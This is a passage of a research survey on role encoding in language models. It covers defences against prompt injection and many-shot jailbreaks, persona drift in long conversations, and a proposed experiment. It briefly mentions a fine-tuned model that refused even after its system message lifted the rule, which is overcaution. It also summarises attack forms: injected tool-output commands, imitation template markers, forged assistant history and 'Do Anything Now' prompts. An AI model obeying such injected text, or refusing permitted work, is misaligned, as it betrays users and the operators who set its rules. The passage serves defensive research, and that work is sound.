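The learned vector barely helped, and it made results worse on the last test, although Zverev and colleagues report a slight gain there. The rotation's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Nearly all of its improvement on the last test came from Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while Llama 2 7B became more vulnerable. Scores for general usefulness stayed close to those of the standard models, with one exception for Mistral.

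Probes suggest that the two methods differ because the rotation's effect lasts into later layers. With either method, a linear classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, separating them became about as hard in the model with the learned vector as in a standard model, while it remained easiest in the rotated model. To test whether the rotation affects behaviour, the researchers removed it from only the injected commands. The model then carried out those commands almost twice as often.

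Kariyappa and Suh counter the fading of role signals by adding them at intermediate layers, so that the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* become *h* + *s*(*ℓ*, role). In *Role embeddings*, Panickssery and Ackerman (2025) propose a similar method, which they call "coloring" the tokens. The basic version adds a role vector at the input, and a more intrusive version adds it at several layers. They designed the method with many-shot attacks in mind, so it is the closest of these proposals to a test of the character's stability. However, in their paper on those attacks, separate vectors for user and assistant gave no protection.

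### More recent methods

Later work marks the source of text in other ways. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second learned vector for each role to the method of Wu and colleagues. In *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), the application gives the transformer the origin of each piece of text as a separate signal. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses learned gates on attention, and *Semantic Overlays* (2026) annotates text without using tokens or steering vectors. A more radical design by Su and colleagues gives each role its own stream.

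Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies they reviewed of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams had not tested injections with imitation template markers. This is a serious omission, since such markers fool leading models. In principle, labeling every token should work well against them, because an imitation marker typed on a web page would carry the same outside-data label as the rest of the page.

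It may be impossible to protect a model completely against prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that there can be no guarantee against it if the model processes instructions and data in the same vector space with no enforced separation between them. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so a stronger role encoding could still make attacks much rarer.

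*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends against injected commands without retraining the model. For each model, it compares the activations for injected commands that the model follows with those for commands it resists. The difference gives a direction that roughly means "treat this as an instruction". The defence subtracts this direction from the activations at every token of a tool's output, then rescales them to their original length. Across five open models, it lowered the rate of successful hijacking on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93–100% of their normal usefulness, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the tool's output. An adaptive attacker still succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time on the two models tested most thoroughly, down from 67% and 73%.

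How these directions relate to role probes matters for the common-cause hypothesis. On gpt-oss-20b, the best edit included a small amount of the probe's user-to-tool direction. On Qwen3-30B, the procedure used only the behavioural direction. Russinovich concludes that the role signal influences obedience in one model but not in another. If so, a stronger role encoding may not even stop injection in every model unless training also makes the model act on that encoding.

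None of these studies measured the model's position on the Assistant Axis or its drift over a long conversation. Wu and colleagues came closest by testing jailbreaks that included "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play an assistant without rules. Their role vectors improved resistance in models trained on two of three datasets and made little difference on the third. Correct role labels shouldn't help against "Do Anything Now" prompts, because the user asks for the persona openly. They may have helped because the default system message in the training data told the model to be safe and honest, which made part of the character a system instruction that a user has no authority to cancel.

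The protection did not extend to stronger jailbreaks. Against adaptive attacks, some of which included a few invented examples of compliance, the models gave safe answers at most 4% of the time with or without role vectors. Wu and colleagues had not expected an improvement. They trained only on single exchanges, and their test of longer conversations measured answer quality, which is weak evidence about character.

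### Relabelling speakers in simulated dialogues

Changing the role labels gives some evidence about character, at least for personas that a prompt assigns. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) simulated conversations between a client with a persona, such as a student worried about money, and a responder. Both are chat models trained to write the assistant's lines. If they receive the same transcript with the same labels, one model's input will have its partner's messages under the assistant label.

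Luo and Laban store each message under the speaker's fixed identity and relabel the history before each turn. Before the client's turn, they label the client's earlier messages SELF and the responder's PARTNER. Before the responder's turn, they swap the labels. The words and their order stay the same.

To measure drift, they asked the client three questions before the conversation and again at intervals: what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They converted each answer into an embedding and calculated one minus the cosine similarity between the new answer and the original. The score is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and can't exceed 2. They used 50 personas with three conversations each. The table shows how much relabelling changed the drift:

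| Model in both roles | Principles | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.024 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.006 |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.008 |

Drift fell in every case, but the reductions are small, and DeepSeek's result for motivation is indistinguishable from chance. The effects range from 0.05 to 0.75 of the standard deviation between conversations. The paper calls the reduction in drift substantial, which is fair for GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress but not for the other two models' motivation results.

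Relabelling had a much clearer effect on what Luo and Laban call echoing, in which a model abandons its own role and takes on its partner's. In one example, a client who had asked for help with financial planning began advising the responder to make a budget. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary transcripts, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelling. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the true rate may not be zero, although false alarms are likely when real cases are rare.

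The client that starts giving advice has slipped into the assistant character, so relabelling keeps it *out* of its default character. Relabelling also corrects labels that were misleading from the client's point of view, which is different from making correct labels more salient. Mixing up the speakers seems to explain why a model takes on its partner's role, but clearing up the confusion changed the persona's answers only a little. Luo and Laban suggest two other causes that relabelling doesn't remove. Post-training pulls every chat model toward helpfulness, and each model imitates patterns in what the other has just written.

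### Training the character directly

Developers could instead leave the role encoding alone and train the model to keep its character. Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot experiments offer the best available comparison because they tested both approaches. Only fine-tuning on recoveries worked. The recovery examples taught the model what to do after a run of bad replies, which is information that a record of who wrote those replies doesn't contain.

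Chen and colleagues proposed another method, which adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model learns less of it from the data. This protects the character from bad training data, but it doesn't directly teach the model to keep its character through a long conversation.

A model can learn shortcuts from character training, just as it can from role training. A model trained to recover from insults may learn to spot insults but remain just as susceptible to a conversation that slowly becomes more intimate. To check for this, an experimenter would have to leave whole kinds of drift out of the training data and test the model on them. The training data would also need ordinary role-play that the model is supposed to continue. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse every persona, much as the fine-tuned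 GPT-3.5 refused even when the system message had lifted the rule.

Developers could combine stronger role encoding with training that requires the model to use it. In the experiments with learned vectors and rotations, they marked the source of the text and hoped that ordinary instruction data would teach the model to use this information. They could add examples in which the correct reply depends on recognising that an enthusiastic or hostile passage came from somebody else.

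### Where a stronger encoding could help

Stronger role encoding is most promising against forged assistant text. If an attacker puts an invented conversation in a user's message, every token would carry the user's mark, including the lines attributed to the assistant. The improvement from 7% to 40% against forged replies supports this, though that attack aimed to make the model print one word, not to change its character. The result from the small Llama model also supports it, since the model ignored harmful examples once they lost their genuine labels.

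A mark on every token might also prevent the cases in which Claude appeared to write itself an instruction and then obey it. Because the software can identify the tokens the model generated, it could mark them all as model output, including any line that begins with "Human:". Every token of the instruction would then carry evidence that the model wrote it, instead of that evidence appearing only in a label some distance back.

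Stronger role encoding might also help in conversations between two models. If the models converge because each treats its partner's text as its own, stronger role marks should reduce the convergence, but they should make no difference if each model is only responding to warmth with more warmth.

Personas assigned late in a long system prompt might also become more stable, because a vector for the system role would be the same throughout the prompt.

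Stronger role encoding would help less with openly requested personas and emotional conversations, because the model probably already represents the roles correctly in those cases. At most, clearer encoding might make it easier to train the model not to take its character from a user's mood.

### A tighter bond to a bad history

Strengthening the encoding may also have a drawback. The model gives marked text whatever influence it has learned to give that source, whether or not the text deserves it. When Wu and colleagues gave outside data the vector for user text, resistance to a simple injection fell from 87% to 77% in the model they had trained on conflicts between roles. Similarly, obedience nearly doubled after Zverev and colleagues replaced the rotated vectors. Neither team tried the equivalent for assistant text, but there is little reason to expect a different result.

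Invented replies under a real assistant label could therefore become more persuasive, and the role encoding would have worked exactly as designed.

The same could happen without any falsification. Most models in the coding sessions of *ContextEcho* had moved away from their cautious register, and their earlier replies served as precedents for later ones. Giving more weight to the model's own past words may make this drift harder to reverse. Recovery can also depend on the user. In the experiment with the information broker, ordinary questions brought Qwen back into the assistant's range. An encoding that kept the user's text from affecting the model's character would prevent this kind of recovery as well as drift caused by the user.

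Finer categories could reduce part of the risk. Wu and colleagues note that developers can subdivide the roles, for instance into different kinds of outside data. Assistant text could likewise have one mark if the model generated it and another if a developer supplied it. This would make a falsified history recognisable, but not a history that had drifted by itself, because the model did generate that text.

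### A decisive experiment

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to change only the role encoding. They could train two versions of one base model on the same multi-turn conversations, with the same delimiters and no examples of attacks or drift. One version would have ordinary token vectors, while the other would also have a role signal added to every token at several layers, with distinct signals for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.

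Two further versions would help to interpret the result. One would add the extra signals to randomly chosen messages, regardless of role, to test whether any disturbance of the vectors has the same effect. The other would use ordinary vectors and additional training on recovering from drift, to show how much character training achieves by itself. Each version would need several training runs, since chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect.

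Before testing character, the researchers would have to confirm that the role signal affects the model. A probe isn't enough, because it could simply detect the vectors they had added. They should use text whose style contradicts its label, then swap the role signals on a passage and check that the model's behaviour changes. Mogford failed to settle why forged reasoning succeeds, partly because his steering hardly changed behaviour, so the results couldn't be evidence against either explanation.

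The models would then face five tests:

- **Injection.** Commands in tool output, with and without imitation markers, from an attacker who can revise them.
- **Forged examples.** Many-shot prompts inside a user's message, with harmless text of the same length as a control.
- **False history.** The same examples under genuine assistant labels.
- **Open requests.** Ordinary role-play, and personas meant to extract harmful answers.
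- **Long conversations.** Emotional, philosophical and coding sessions in which every label is correct and each model has written its own replies.

The last test should include some conversations that have already drifted, then continue them with ordinary requests to measure how quickly each model recovers. In every test, the researchers should record the model's position on an Assistant Axis rebuilt for each version, along with harmful answers and behaviour on practical tasks. They need to measure both axis position and behaviour because in *ContextEcho*, steering restored a model's position on the axis but not its cautious manner.

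The number of conversations matters because the effect may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between matched pairs, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about (2.8/0.3)², or 87, pairs. For a difference of 0.1, they need 784. The effects of relabelling in *SPASM* covered the whole range from 0.1 to 0.3.

### The angle between role and character

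The experiment should also compare the direction for the assistant role with the Assistant Axis. A role probe has a weight vector for each role, but the assistant's vector can't be used by itself. Adding the same vector to the weights of every role leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the vectors are meaningful. A suitable direction *u* is the assistant's weight vector minus the average of the others. If *v* is the Assistant Axis at the same layer, the angle *θ* between them satisfies

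cos *θ* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

If the two directions were at 90 degrees, moving along one would not change the position on the other. At any other angle *θ*, a push of size *a* along *u* changes the position on the axis by *a* cos *θ*. For example, if cos *θ* is 0.2 (an angle of about 78 degrees), a push of 10 units moves the model 2 units toward the default assistant.

Even a cosine of 0.2 would be far from chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, so probes trained on shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline. The two directions also come from different material, the probe from neutral text under a label and the axis from replies in character, so researchers would have to measure the angle on both kinds of text.

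A small angle would show only that the two measurements are correlated. Ye and colleagues built their probes to detect roles, and a direction that is good for detecting a role may be poor for steering the model. The researchers should therefore also compute *u* as a simple difference in average activations, which is how the Assistant Axis is defined, and steer with it. If steering toward the assistant role made the model both more assistant-like on the axis and less willing to adopt a harmful persona, role and character would share some of the same internal mechanisms.

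### Predicted results

The hypotheses predict different patterns when the stronger encoding works as intended:

| Test | Common cause | Separate failures | Overlap only in forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Fewer successes | Fewer successes | Fewer successes |
| Forged examples in a user's message | Weaker effect on character | Little change | Weaker effect on character |
| False history under genuine labels | No improvement, perhaps worse | Little change | No improvement, perhaps worse |
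| Open persona requests | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Long conversations with correct labels | Less drift | Little change | Little change |
| Angle between role and axis | Clearly below 90 degrees | Near 90 degrees | No firm prediction |

Long conversations are the critical test, because only the common-cause explanation predicts an improvement there. Even then, drift should fall most in conversations where probes had found the ordinary model misidentifying who was speaking before it drifted. If drift fell equally in conversations without such errors, the role signals would probably be steadying the model in some other way.

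Greater drift in long conversations, or slower recovery, would suggest that stronger role encoding had tied the model more closely to its own history. That result would still be consistent with a common mechanism, since role encoding would affect the character, but strengthening it would make the character less stable. If the model also began to refuse ordinary role-play, it would have become more rigid, and any apparent gain in stability would be less valuable.

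Nobody appears to have run this comparison. Existing studies have tested role vectors against injection and many-shot attacks, and relabelling against drift in assigned personas, but they used different models and measures. Researchers could start with a test that needs fewer resources, using a model that already has a self-index. They could let the model drift, remove the internal mark that identifies its earlier replies as its own, leave the words in place, and see whether the next reply is closer to the default assistant. If it is, the model's recognition of those replies as its own helps to sustain the drift. If it isn't, even though the edit changed the model's answers about who wrote the replies, the words alone are probably enough to sustain it.
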